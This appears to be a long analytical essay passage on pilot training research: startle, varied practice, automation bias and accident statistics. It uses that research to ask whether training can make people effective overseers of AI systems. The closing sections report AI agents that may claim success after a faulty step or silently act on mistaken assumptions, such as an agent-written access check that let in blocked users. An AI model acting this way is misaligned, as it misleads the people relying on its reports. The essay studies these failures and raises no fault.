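An experiment can separate these influences. In 2013 Steve Casner of NASA and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a simulator test of 18 active Boeing 747 pilots. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that the pilots first faced emergencies in the form they had practised, and all 18 responded correctly to each one. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in circumstances that training didn't usually include, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

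The same pilots used the same procedures, so a lack of skill in carrying them out can't explain the difference. The pilots had trouble recognising which procedure the situation called for. Geven said that people have to learn this kind of recognition and that ordinary drills leave it out. Casner pointed out that pilots in a drill can predict which emergency is coming and when.

Even a small surprise can affect a well-rehearsed response. Dutch researchers had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall twice, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. According to PsyPost (2018), the surprise stall came about five seconds before the pilots reached the landmark where they expected it, while they were rating how sick they felt. The surprise made them follow the recovery procedure less closely. Annemarie Landman, who led the study, told PsyPost that a surprised pilot first has to make sense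 of what is happening, and that scripted training gives no practice at this.

Part of the problem may be physical. A startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden or threatening, while a surprise is a mismatch between events and expectations. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, warns that startled pilots can abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. In a simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026), pilots who were more startled by an event were slower to respond to sounds in a second task. But pilots weren't slowest to respond in the scenarios that startled them most, probably because workload and the demands of flying by hand mattered more.

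Training may not be able to stop the startle reflex, but it can make fewer situations surprising and give pilots something to do while they recover.

### Half an hour of varied practice

Some of the same Dutch researchers then tested whether a different kind of practice would help. They put 20 airline pilots in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type few of them knew well. If one engine fails, the other pulls the aircraft to one side. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the ailerons, the panels on the wings that control roll, but both become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they can no longer overcome the pull of one engine at high power, so the pilot has to land at high speed or use little power.

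Each pilot practised for about 30 minutes on 14 short runs, six with an engine failure on takeoff, four with a rudder failure and four with an engine failure in flight. Ten pilots had predictable practice, in which they knew what would fail and repeated nearly identical runs of one type before moving to the next. The other ten had varied practice, in which they knew only that something would fail, and the type of failure changed after every two runs. The timing, the wind and the affected side also changed. Between the two runs of each pair, the researchers told these pilots what had failed and how to respond.

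All 20 then flew from an unfamiliar airport. The right engine lost most of its power during takeoff, and the rudder later became much less effective. Neither group had practised landing in this condition.

| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
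| Share of the final part of the flight with power reduced on the good engine to balance the aircraft | 46% | 18% |
| Pilots' rating of how easy the problem was to understand, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 |

Three pilots with predictable practice added power when the ailerons stopped working, which made the problem worse. If a failure means not landing on the runway, varied practice reduced the failure rate to 10%, from 80% with predictable practice, although both groups had spent the same time in the simulator. This is a serious problem for an argument in which training is a single quantity, d.

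The samples were small, so the true effect could be much smaller. The test also came soon after the practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted until a pilot's next recurrent training. The researchers also built the test around the principle the pilots had practised.

In a second test, the airspeed indicator began to read falsely low, with the error growing by one knot every second. Neither group had practised this problem. The pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups also reported similar levels of surprise and startle. Varied practice had taught pilots to handle uneven thrust, but this test gave no sign that it had made them better at handling surprises in general.

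### Other courses that helped

The 2013 working group heard about a course outside the United States that first taught trainees to control the flight path by hand, then introduced simple automatic modes, and later more complex ones, as other ways to control it. These trainees anticipated and recognised automation surprises better than a control group from a more traditional course, and intervened much sooner. The working group warned that the study had limitations and that its results might not apply to the whole industry, but thought the approach deserved more research. Airbus had proposed a similar approach for the A350.

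In *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions* (2016), Michael Gillen gave a much shorter course to half of 40 airline crews. According to Flight Safety Foundation, it consisted of a briefing and an hour in the simulator, in which crews learned a set of callouts for any sudden emergency. They were to put the nose on the horizon, set power to 80%, level the wings, analyse the problem and only then decide what to do. The trained crews flew significantly better than the others in the surprise scenarios that followed.

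The callouts would have suited the first seconds of the Air France 447 emergency quite well, because they give pilots a safe attitude to hold before they understand the problem. They would have helped the Asiana crew less, because that crew did not know they had an emergency.

But airlines can't easily add all the missing practice. ACT ARC (2017), the committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommended training for automation that fails to engage, disconnects unexpectedly or receives the wrong data. Its examples included a pilot who dials an assigned heading into the speed window and a crew that receives the weight and balance sheet for another aircraft. In one industry sample the committee cites, pilots failed to notice 44% of such errors. However, the simulators of the time had no easy way to introduce an error without the crew's knowledge, so instructors had to wait for pilots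 to make one or just discuss it. The committee wanted airlines to do what they could with existing equipment, but careless planning evidently wasn't the only reason for some of the omissions.

### Why people stop checking reliable automation

People make two kinds of errors with automated aids. In an omission error, they miss a problem because the automation didn't alert them to it. In a commission error, they follow incorrect automated advice, either without checking other information or despite contrary evidence.

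Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains both complacency and automation bias mainly in terms of attention. An operator with several tasks can't watch everything at once. A manual task goes wrong quickly if neglected, whereas the automated task usually carries on without trouble, so the operator shifts attention towards the manual tasks. Because nothing bad happens until the automation fails, the operator has no reason to shift it back.

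This account gives no reason to expect experts to be immune to complacency, meaning too little checking of automation. They may understand the system better, but they have also spent more time watching it work. The review found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. More practice with a system that always works could even strengthen the habit.

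In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured the effect in 80 students. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%).

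The students with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right. They even underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. On six other events, the aid gave instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time. A general warning that an aid is fallible doesn't make people check it every time.

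Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for the others. They responded correctly more often when the aid's directions were right but were worse at catching its mistakes, so anyone who studied only the six missed announcements would conclude that the aid was harmful. It did not significantly affect how well they tracked the target.

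The students had only a few minutes of practice, so we can't tell from their results what training can do. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) therefore tested professional pilots of computerised airliners in simulated flights. The pilots missed roughly half of the automation failures that affected the flight, and the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss them. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, and some recalled seeing other signs of a fire that had not been there.

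Mosier and colleagues tried making some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, this result came only from a later analysis of the data, and those pilots may simply have been more careful. The result doesn't show that a course could create the same attitude.

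This experiment is good evidence that ordinary professional training doesn't remove automation bias. But it didn't compare different courses, so the critic can reply that these pilots had never had training aimed at the bias.

### Training aimed at automation bias

Two experiments did try such training, and each reduced one kind of error but not the other.

In the first, Skitka and colleagues compared students working alone with students in crews of two. Some students learned about automation bias and the errors it causes. The version published in 2000 reports that this training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

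The second study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the aid failing to raise alarms, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later watched more carefully for missed alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did and followed wrong ones just as often.

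People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. The same laboratory found that trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses checked its diagnoses more afterwards, though not always enough. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* also found that a failure affects users more strongly than a good experience does. An occasional staged failure could therefore help even among many uneventful hours.

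Both courses made some errors rarer but didn't eliminate them, which is consistent with the review's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias. A course that explained the bias and also staged both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses might reduce both kinds of error. The experiments didn't test that combination, and their participants were not airline pilots going back to six months of work with automation that almost never fails.

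### Whether anyone can teach monitoring

One airline told the 2013 working group that it trained its pilots for far longer than the minimum, but that they still had trouble understanding some of the systems. This kind of case would support Premise 3, but it is a single anecdote. The working group used it to argue that training methods matter as well as hours. The airline may have spent the extra time on the same button-pressing that other trainers complained about.

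Research on monitoring is more informative. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, looked for useful methods in aviation, medicine, air traffic control, driving and elite sport. They advise against three popular ideas:

- **Teaching a scan pattern.** They found no evidence that skilled pilots follow a fixed sequence across the whole cockpit. In one study, inexperienced pilots who learned a scan and also received a simple explanation of how the controls worked did much better than those who learned only the scan.
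- **Telling pilots to try harder.** People's attention to a monitoring task can decline within 15 minutes, and reminders to stay vigilant don't change this.
- **Training pilots to switch attention between tasks.** The few studies that tried to train people to regulate attention or manage workload did not improve their performance.

Mumaw and colleagues are more hopeful about teaching pilots what to expect. A pilot who knows what the aircraft should do next will look for the right information and notice when it is missing. They suggest, for example, that the flying pilot tell the other pilot which mode should engage, and how far before the next point on the route to speak up if it hasn't. This could have helped the Boeing 747 pilots who looked at VNAV ALT on the mode display and did nothing, because the label would have differed from the mode the flying pilot had named. They also recommend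 planning work so that pilots have fewer other tasks when the flight path needs the most attention.

The evidence for these methods is thin, however. In a European trial of situation awareness training, the trained pilots did no better or worse in their second simulator session than in their first, while the control group got worse. Mumaw and colleagues also mention three newer studies that taught airline pilots to form better expectations or find relevant information, but the results were unpublished at the time.

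Four years later, Sarter (2024) reviewed the research again in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* and held focus groups with 12 aviation professionals. She found that experts agreed on the need for better monitoring but still did not know what effective scanning or training involved. Existing guidance mostly described the desired result rather than how to achieve it. Some airlines hoped eye tracking would let instructors see what trainees were looking at, but the equipment and methods needed more work.

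The critic can still say that the right training course exists and nobody has found it. That may be true, but it makes the objection much less useful. Airlines can add a known lesson to a syllabus that omits it. But if researchers have looked for the lesson for decades without finding it, a regulator can't rely on it when deciding how much to trust human supervision.

### Skills that fade

Skills learned in a good course can also fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and Recker (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step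 and recognising a failed instrument.

Pilots who more often thought about unrelated things while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills only if they stay mentally involved in the flight. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) warns more generally that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need to adapt to the unexpected.

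This result suggests that the pilots had once learned the skills, so their original courses must have covered them. But it doesn't show a limit to what training can do, since more frequent practice might keep the skills fresh. Pilots train for a few days a year and spend hundreds of hours watching automation that seldom needs help, so recurrent courses have to counteract habits that pilots learn on the job.

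### Stall training after Air France 447

The reform of stall training is the largest recent attempt to close a known gap in pilot training. Before it, airline pilots usually practised only the approach to a stall, recovering at the first warning by adding power and trying to lose as little height as possible. This could discourage them from lowering the nose, the essential step once the wing has stalled. Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, less than four months before Air France 447. According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (2025), its crew responded to a stall by pulling back on the controls and overriding the automatic protection.

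The manufacturers later agreed unanimously on a recovery procedure and training scenarios, which they set out in *AUPRTA Rev 3.0* (2017), a training aid published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The aid also covers upsets, in which an aircraft unintentionally reaches a dangerous attitude or speed, and lists misuse of automation among their causes. The compulsory extended envelope training described earlier now includes recovery from a full stall.

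Pilots must learn to react at once to a stall warning, but in the new exercises they may have to ignore it until the wing stalls so that they can practise recovering from a full stall. An instructor has to make sure that they don't ignore the warning out of habit when they return to airline flying.

Evidence that the reforms work is limited. Rosenkrans (2013) reports that pilots at some airlines that adopted the training early responded enthusiastically, but their enthusiasm doesn't show that the training made them safer. The Dutch stall experiment is a reason for caution, since pilots followed the recovery procedure less closely when the stall came five seconds early. The reforms have pilots practise what the Air France copilots never had. How much this would help a crew in the same position depends on whether instructors stage unexpected stalls.

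### Which failures training can reduce

Training can most clearly reduce failures caused by a missing fact or an unpractised response. Pilots can't allow for MCAS or the 777's HOLD mode if nobody explains them, and copilots who have handled unreliable airspeed only near the ground are poorly prepared for it at 35,000 feet. For these failures, the critic is largely right and Premise 3 is doubtful. Varied and unannounced practice also helps pilots recognise a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form. However, the best experiment on this had only 20 participants and did not test how long the benefit lasted.

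Training has done much less to reduce people's tendency to stop checking automation that works. Professional pilots have this tendency, experience doesn't cure it, and the courses targeting it reduced some errors but left others as common as before. The Asiana crew's failure to watch their airspeed was at least partly an example of it. Premise 3 is well supported for failures of this kind.

This evidence supports a narrower premise than the original. Omitted training does not explain all of the pilots' failures, and it explains failures to keep checking least well. The evidence doesn't show that some failures would persist under any training, so the strict-ceiling reading remains unproven. The comparison reading is also somewhat weaker, because a regulator can't tell from training hours alone which group is better trained. The Dutch pilots had equal time in the simulator, but those with predictable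 practice failed eight times as often as the others.

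## What accident records can show about training

The Dutch engine-failure experiment could compare two kinds of practice because the researchers counted the pilots who landed safely as well as those who didn't. Accident investigators see only the flights that went wrong. Their reports show that training doesn't prevent every accident, but they can't show how much it helps, because they don't include the problems pilots corrected or the failure rate of untrained people.

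### What accident files leave out

In a 2019 NASA report, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues explain the problem with a story from the Second World War. The Allies wanted to add armour to their aircraft, so a team plotted the bullet holes in those that came back. Abraham Wald, who was overseeing the work, pointed out that aircraft hit in the places with few holes had not returned, so those places needed the armour, rather than the obvious choice of the places with the most holes.

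Accident records leave out the flights on which a pilot dealt with the problem in time. This is the opposite of the bias in the sample Wald's team had, which included only bombers that returned.

Accident records also leave out most of the flights on which pilots failed to correct a problem but no accident followed. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group used data from line audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on a random sample of an airline's flights. Of the unstable approaches the observers saw, 87% ended in a normal landing and another 10% in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, for example by touching down slightly long. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon unstable approaches, so most of these landings were failures to correct a problem, but none would appear in an accident file.

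Accidents themselves are unevenly documented. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that states had completed only 63% of the investigation reports due under international rules for 2019 to 2023. The figure was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose airlines make a million flights, and on 1,000 of them something goes wrong that a pilot has to correct. Trained pilots succeed 990 times and fail 10 times, and every failure causes an accident. Nobody knows how many times the same pilots would have failed without training, but here are two possibilities.

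| Invented figures | Training matters a lot | Training hardly matters |
|---|---|---|
| Flights needing correction | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures by trained pilots | 10 | 10 |
| Failures if the pilots had been untrained | 500 | 11 |
| Failures that training prevented | 490 | 1 |
| Share of failures that training removed | 98% | about 9% |
| Accident reports on file | 10 | 10 |

R(d) is 1% in both cases, but R(0) is 50% in the first and 1.1% in the second. The ten accident reports could be identical in both cases, even though abolishing the training would cause 490 extra accidents in the first and one in the second.

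The file doesn't reveal R(d) either, because it contains the 10 failures but not the 1,000 flights that needed correction. If only 20 flights had needed it, the same ten accidents would mean that trained pilots failed half the time. For accidents that a pilot could have prevented, the relationship is

accidents per flight = q × R(d) × c,

where q is the share of flights that need correction and c is the share of uncorrected problems that end in an accident. In the example, q is 0.001, R(d) is 0.01 and c is 1, which gives ten accidents per million flights. Training pilots to handle problems works mainly by lowering R(d). More reliable aircraft lower q, and safer airports can lower c. An accident rate combines all three.

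### How often pilots put things right

The working group reported that observers in line audits saw equipment malfunctions on 20% of normal flights and adverse weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally programmed it. Crews regularly used procedures and checklists to handle the malfunctions, and the group concluded that the aviation system is designed to rely on crews doing this.

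Malfunctions occurred in more than half of the major incidents the group reviewed, but investigators named them as a factor in only 15% of the accidents. The group treated these incidents as successes because the pilots had kept a malfunction from becoming something worse. The difference between the two figures is consistent with pilots being good at handling malfunctions, but it could also mean that most malfunctions are fairly easy to survive.

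Jon Holbrook, the NASA report's lead author, has combined the 20% figure with Boeing's count of 388 accidents in 244 million jet departures between 2007 and 2016. If the 20% holds worldwide, pilots managed malfunctions on about 49 million of those flights. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, a commonly cited upper figure, it was a factor in about 310 of them. *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), an article from ALPA, the main US pilots' union, concludes that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each accident involving human error.

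This ratio counts every malfunction as a disaster that a pilot averted, but many would have done no harm even if the crew had ignored them. If one malfunction in 1,000 would have caused an accident without the pilots' intervention, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for each accident involving human error. If the fraction was one in 100,000, they prevented fewer than two. Nobody knows the right fraction, and even a reliable count of prevented accidents wouldn't show how many depended on training.

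The calculation is more useful as a warning against the opposite mistake. Holbrook and colleagues cite Uber's plan for flying taxis, in which the company noted that pilot error was a leading cause of fatalities and concluded that full autonomy would be safest. That follows only if the automation would also handle the problems that pilots now correct, and accident records don't count those.

Better data on successes are scarce. Line audits were the only source the working group found that explicitly recorded what crews did well. Reports on major incidents rarely described it, even when the crew had prevented an accident. This may be partly cultural, since the pilots and controllers in the NASA study saw adapting to routine disturbances as just part of their job. The audits also have a weakness, because crews may be more careful with an observer sitting behind them.

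### The rescue of Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 took off from Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes later, as the plane climbed through 7,000 feet, an oil fire in one of its four engines caused a turbine disc to break loose. Fragments punctured the left wing, caused fuel leaks, and disabled one hydraulic system and the antilock brakes. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the FAA, describes how the crew responded.

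The pilots shut down the engine. The aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they circled near the airport to find out what was wrong before trying to land. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two check airmen, who examine other pilots. The captain flew while the others spent about 50 minutes working through procedures for more than 50 failures. One pilot walked into the cabin and saw fuel leaking from the wing.

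The crew discussed what each fuel procedure from the computer would do before carrying it out, and they stopped transferring fuel between the wings because they couldn't be sure the fuel system was intact.

They then had to work out whether they could stop on the runway. The aircraft was 50 tons over its maximum landing weight, and the landing software couldn't produce an answer. The pilots realised that it was calculating for a wet runway, although the runway was dry. When they corrected this, it showed that they would stop with 330 feet to spare.

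They lowered the landing gear with the emergency system. The captain set two engines to equal thrust and controlled the speed with the third. The autopilot disconnected twice during the approach. After the second time, at about 800 feet, he flew by hand. The aircraft stopped 150 metres from the end of the runway. Firefighters covered the leaking fuel with foam. The passengers left by stairs on the other side, and nobody reported an injury.

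The pilots probably handled the engine shutdown, the checklists and the division of work well mostly because of training, since all three are standard parts of airline courses. The source of their decision to stop the fuel transfer is less clear. No ordinary course could have covered this combination of failures, so they had to use judgement. Long experience may have helped, but so may lessons on how the fuel system works.

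The crew also had advantages that don't come from training. The aircraft could still fly after severe damage and had a backup way to lower the landing gear. The runway was dry and close by, and there were five pilots on board, while an airliner normally needs two. To find out how much training contributed, researchers would have to give the same emergency to similar crews with less training.

Some rescues depend on skills the crew never practised together. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic. Its pilots saw a warning that the right wing was short of fuel and transferred some from the left, but that fuel drained out through a broken fuel line. Both engines eventually stopped, and the crew glided for 19 minutes to a runway in the Azores. Everyone on board survived.

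Neither pilot had encountered a fuel leak in training or in flight, and neither had practised a landing like this one. They were also lucky that air traffic control had moved the flight about 60 miles south of its original route, which put the runway within gliding distance. The crew failed to correct one problem and then handled a worse one very well, so it isn't obvious whether to count the flight as a success or a failure of training.

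Sarter and colleagues selected 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented the worst outcome. The cases show what pilots can do, but not how often they succeed, because the sample includes only rescues. A sample of only crashes can't provide a failure rate for the same reason.

### Current accident rates

Airline accidents are now very rare, although the two main international counts for 2025 differ.

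| | IATA | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 38.7 million | 38 million |
| Accidents | 51 | 85 |
| Accidents per million flights | 1.32 | 2.2 |
| Fatal accidents | 8 | 4 |

IATA reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. ICAO, which published its figures in July 2026, uses different criteria and covers only scheduled flights.

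Pilot training may well have contributed to this improvement, but aircraft also changed. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) compares two generations of jets over the past ten years. The older generation, with electronic displays and flight management systems, had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. The newer one, with computerised flight controls that help keep the aircraft within safe limits, had 0.04. Pilots of both need a type rating and recurrent training. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft make most of the newer generation's flights. Airlines with newer jets may also be safer in other ways. Still, a fleet that gradually moves to the newer jets could have fewer accidents even if its pilots' training stayed the same.

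IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents in 2025, and that solid obstacles near runways had probably made some survivable accidents fatal. If the formula above counts only fatal accidents, those obstacles raise c.

Comparing regions doesn't isolate the effect of training either. In 2025, airlines based in Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights, and those based in North Asia had 0.16. Training could explain part of this gap, but so could aircraft, airports, weather, maintenance and government oversight.

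### The 83% fall in the US fatality rate

In the late 1990s, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between the US government and the airline industry, set out to cut the US fatality rate by 80% in ten years. It reported a reduction of 83% by 2007. Training was only one part of the programme, so even this large reduction doesn't show how much training helped.

Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the work, described it in AeroSafety World (2007). To prevent loss of control, for example, the team wanted airlines to train pilots in automation and advanced manoeuvres. It also recommended better procedures, clearer alerts, and new aircraft that resist dangerous manoeuvres. Terrain warning systems helped reduce another major cause of deaths, crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) dates the 83% fall to 1998–2008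 and credits the team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

Matthews himself gave a lower figure, a 73% reduction in risk. The team's analysts scored past accidents by severity, estimated how much each safety measure would have reduced the risk of each accident, and tracked which measures the industry had adopted. The 73% therefore depends partly on their judgement of how well the measures should work.

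The timing may also have made the results look better than they were. The team formed after 13 major fatal accidents had killed 841 people in 30 months, and an unusually bad run is likely to end even if nobody changes anything. The team's ten-year accident baseline, from 1987 to 1996, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it includes most of the bad run.

Fatality rates also vary widely from year to year. ICAO counted fewer fatal accidents in 2025 than in 2024, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

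Fatal accidents are so rare that it is very hard to judge a new syllabus by its safety record. An airline that makes a million flights a year has about a 17% chance of going ten years without a fatal accident if its risk stays at the 2021–2025 average of one per 5.6 million flights. If a new course halves the risk, the chance rises to about 41%. A decade without a fatal accident would therefore be only weak evidence that the course worked. Holbrook and colleagues add that a system this safe goes through many thousands of other changes while people wait for a difference to show in the accident statistics.

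### How to measure training's effect

Researchers can learn much more from events common enough to count. The cleanest method is a randomised simulator trial, which assigns pilots to courses at random and then gives them all the same unannounced problems. Such a trial could even estimate R(0), which researchers can never observe in airline operations. Pilots who can fly by hand but have not yet studied an aircraft's automation are close to untrained in supervising it. Researchers could test half of them before the course and half after it, and compare how often each group fails to step in.

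The trials would have to be much larger than those described so far. Detecting a fall in failures from 10% to 5% takes about 430 pilots in each group, if each pilot faces one problem and the researchers want an 80% chance of finding the effect. Testing each pilot on several problems would reduce that number. However, simulator results may not carry over fully to real flights. Valerie Gawron of MITRE, which runs the FAA's research centre, says the industry has never had broad measures of what happens when safety problems arise on commercial flights, where the pressure on pilots is different.

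An airline could get closer to real conditions by introducing a new syllabus in stages. It might divide its pilots into eight groups, draw lots for the order, and train two groups every three months. Until the last groups finished, it could compare pilots who had taken the course with pilots who hadn't. Both would be flying the same aircraft in the same season, so new equipment or bad weather would affect them about equally. But trained and untrained pilots would often fly together, so analysts would need to record how many people in each cockpit had taken the course.

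The airline would also need a sensible measure of failure. Flight recorders can show how long a crew let the speed drift, but not always why. Holbrook and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% fully followed the published arrival path. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding storms, so counting every deviation as an error could mean counting good decisions as failures.

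Repeated line audits can help with this, because an observer sees both the problem and the crew's response. If malfunctions occurred on 20% of flights, the working group's figure, an audit of 1,000 flights would find about 200 with malfunctions. The share that crews handled badly would be a direct estimate of R(d) for malfunctions. According to the working group, many airlines already repeat their audits after several years to measure the effects of changes in training or operations. An airline that changed both at once would need a comparison group to separate their effects.

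Repeated simulator checks would show how long the benefit lasts. Researchers could test pilots one, six and twelve months after a course, with different problems each time so that nobody could prepare for them. If they also compared at least three amounts of practice, they could begin to plot R(d) and find out whether extra hours bring diminishing returns.

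## Whether the comparison holds for people who oversee AI

Premise 4 is plausible for noticing that an AI system has gone wrong, but doubtful for responding. Noticing seems at least as hard to teach as noticing a wrong mode in a cockpit. Responding is usually much easier than it is for a pilot, because a person who doubts an AI system's answer can often stop and check it, while a pilot has to keep flying.

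### A doctor, an office worker and a pilot

Two people who oversee AI can have jobs that differ from each other about as much as they differ from a pilot's. A doctor might type a patient's symptoms and test results into a chatbot, which suggests a diagnosis with reasons, and then decide whether to accept it. An office worker might use an AI agent, a system that works through other software to carry out tasks by itself. The agent reads the worker's email, books travel and pays invoices, asking for permission before some of these actions.

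| | Airline pilot | Doctor reviewing an AI diagnosis | Employee approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds near the ground, longer in cruise | Usually minutes to days, less in an emergency | As long as the employee likes if the agent waits, none if it doesn't ask |
| Feedback | The aircraft's speed and height soon reveal many errors | Often weeks later, or never | Quick if something visibly fails, otherwise slow or absent |
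| Visibility of errors | Instruments, a mode display and some alerts | A wrong diagnosis reads like a right one | The agent may report success after a faulty step |
| Stability of the system | Largely the same modes for years | The provider can change the model at any time | The model and the tools it uses can both change |
| Independent check | Other instruments, and the view outside in good weather | Examination, tests and the doctor's own knowledge | Depends on whether the employee could do the task |
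| Workload | Long quiet periods with sudden peaks | A steady queue of patients | Repeated requests on top of other work |
| Personal stake | The pilot's own life | The patient's health and the doctor's career | Usually money, data or embarrassment |
| Second person | Another pilot, and air traffic control | Colleagues, if the doctor asks | Often nobody |

Feedback probably matters most for training. A pilot who forgets to engage a mode soon finds out, and the experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator rarely made this mistake. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may never hear about it if the patient recovers anyway or goes to another hospital. The doctor could review AI advice for years without learning which kinds to distrust.

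A pilot's personal stake may matter less than it seems. The Asiana crew's own lives were at risk, and they still didn't watch their airspeed. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people answered questions with help from a model that was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right.

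Having a second person may also be a smaller advantage, at least against automation bias. In Skitka's experiment with students, crews of two made as many automation bias errors as people working alone. But a second pilot also shares the workload and can take the controls, and the office worker has no equivalent colleague.

### Why AI may be harder to oversee

An instructor can teach Boeing 777 pilots that the autothrottle stops controlling speed in HOLD and demonstrate it in a simulator, and it will still be true next year. AI agents have no comparable list of modes. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures in advance. An instructor can teach overseers about common kinds of error, such as invented sources, but can't tell them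 what will trigger the next one.

AI errors also tend to come without a warning. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, and only 35% of the time if it had one. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the advice, so some may have approved a source because the answer had already convinced them, but a reference that looks relevant is still poor protection against a wrong answer.

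An AI agent's error can spread when no one notices it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such failures, describes how an agent can take several steps based on a mistaken assumption without showing the user any sign of it. In one example, an agent from Lovable, a company whose AI builds software, wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. The fault reached more than 170 apps before anyone noticed.

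Training can also go out of date. A pilot who moves to a different type of airliner needs a new type rating, but a provider can replace the model behind a product overnight. Overseers who learned where the old model tended to fail may then check the wrong things. The new model may well make fewer mistakes, but that would give people another reason to stop checking.

Some overseers can't do the work they are checking. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which the AI model had low confidence. One form of help, called "top-2", raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly. On the 76 it had got wrong, where the researchers most wanted an independent human view, the gain was only 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. Seeing the model's output led people to adopt its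 wrong answers more often than not.

### Dekker and Woods on autonomous systems

Woods, who co-authored the early simulator studies of mode confusion, draws a more general lesson with Dekker in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). The paper is about "literal-minded" automation, which can't tell whether its model of the world matches the actual world. Such a system may take an action that would be right in a different situation. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX fits this description well, because it did what Boeing had designed it to do, but in response to a false sensor reading.

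Somebody then has to recognise that the automation is misbehaving and redirect it. Dekker and Woods regard this shift from watching to acting as difficult in itself, and harder still if the system doesn't show what it is doing or will do next and is clumsy to redirect. They note that researchers have warned of this danger for more than 70 years, and argue that it grows as organisations deploy increasingly autonomous systems. In the slides *When AI agents misbehave*, Woods (2025) applies the argument to AI agents and adds that more capable agents will do more damage when they go wrong.

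This argument rests on accidents and theory, so we can't use it to estimate how often overseers will fail. It also concerns systems with the authority to act, such as the office worker's agent when it pays an invoice without asking. The doctor's chatbot lacks that authority, because nothing happens to the patient until the doctor decides. The danger there is that the doctor will accept a wrong answer, rather than be too late to stop an action.

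### Why AI may be easier to oversee

The Air France copilots had less than four and a half minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the crash, and they had to fly by hand throughout. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can usually order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again the next day. The office worker can leave a payment unapproved until someone has looked at the invoice. Neither needs an equivalent of stall recovery, so a course for them could use the time that airlines must spend on flying skills to teach them to spot errors.

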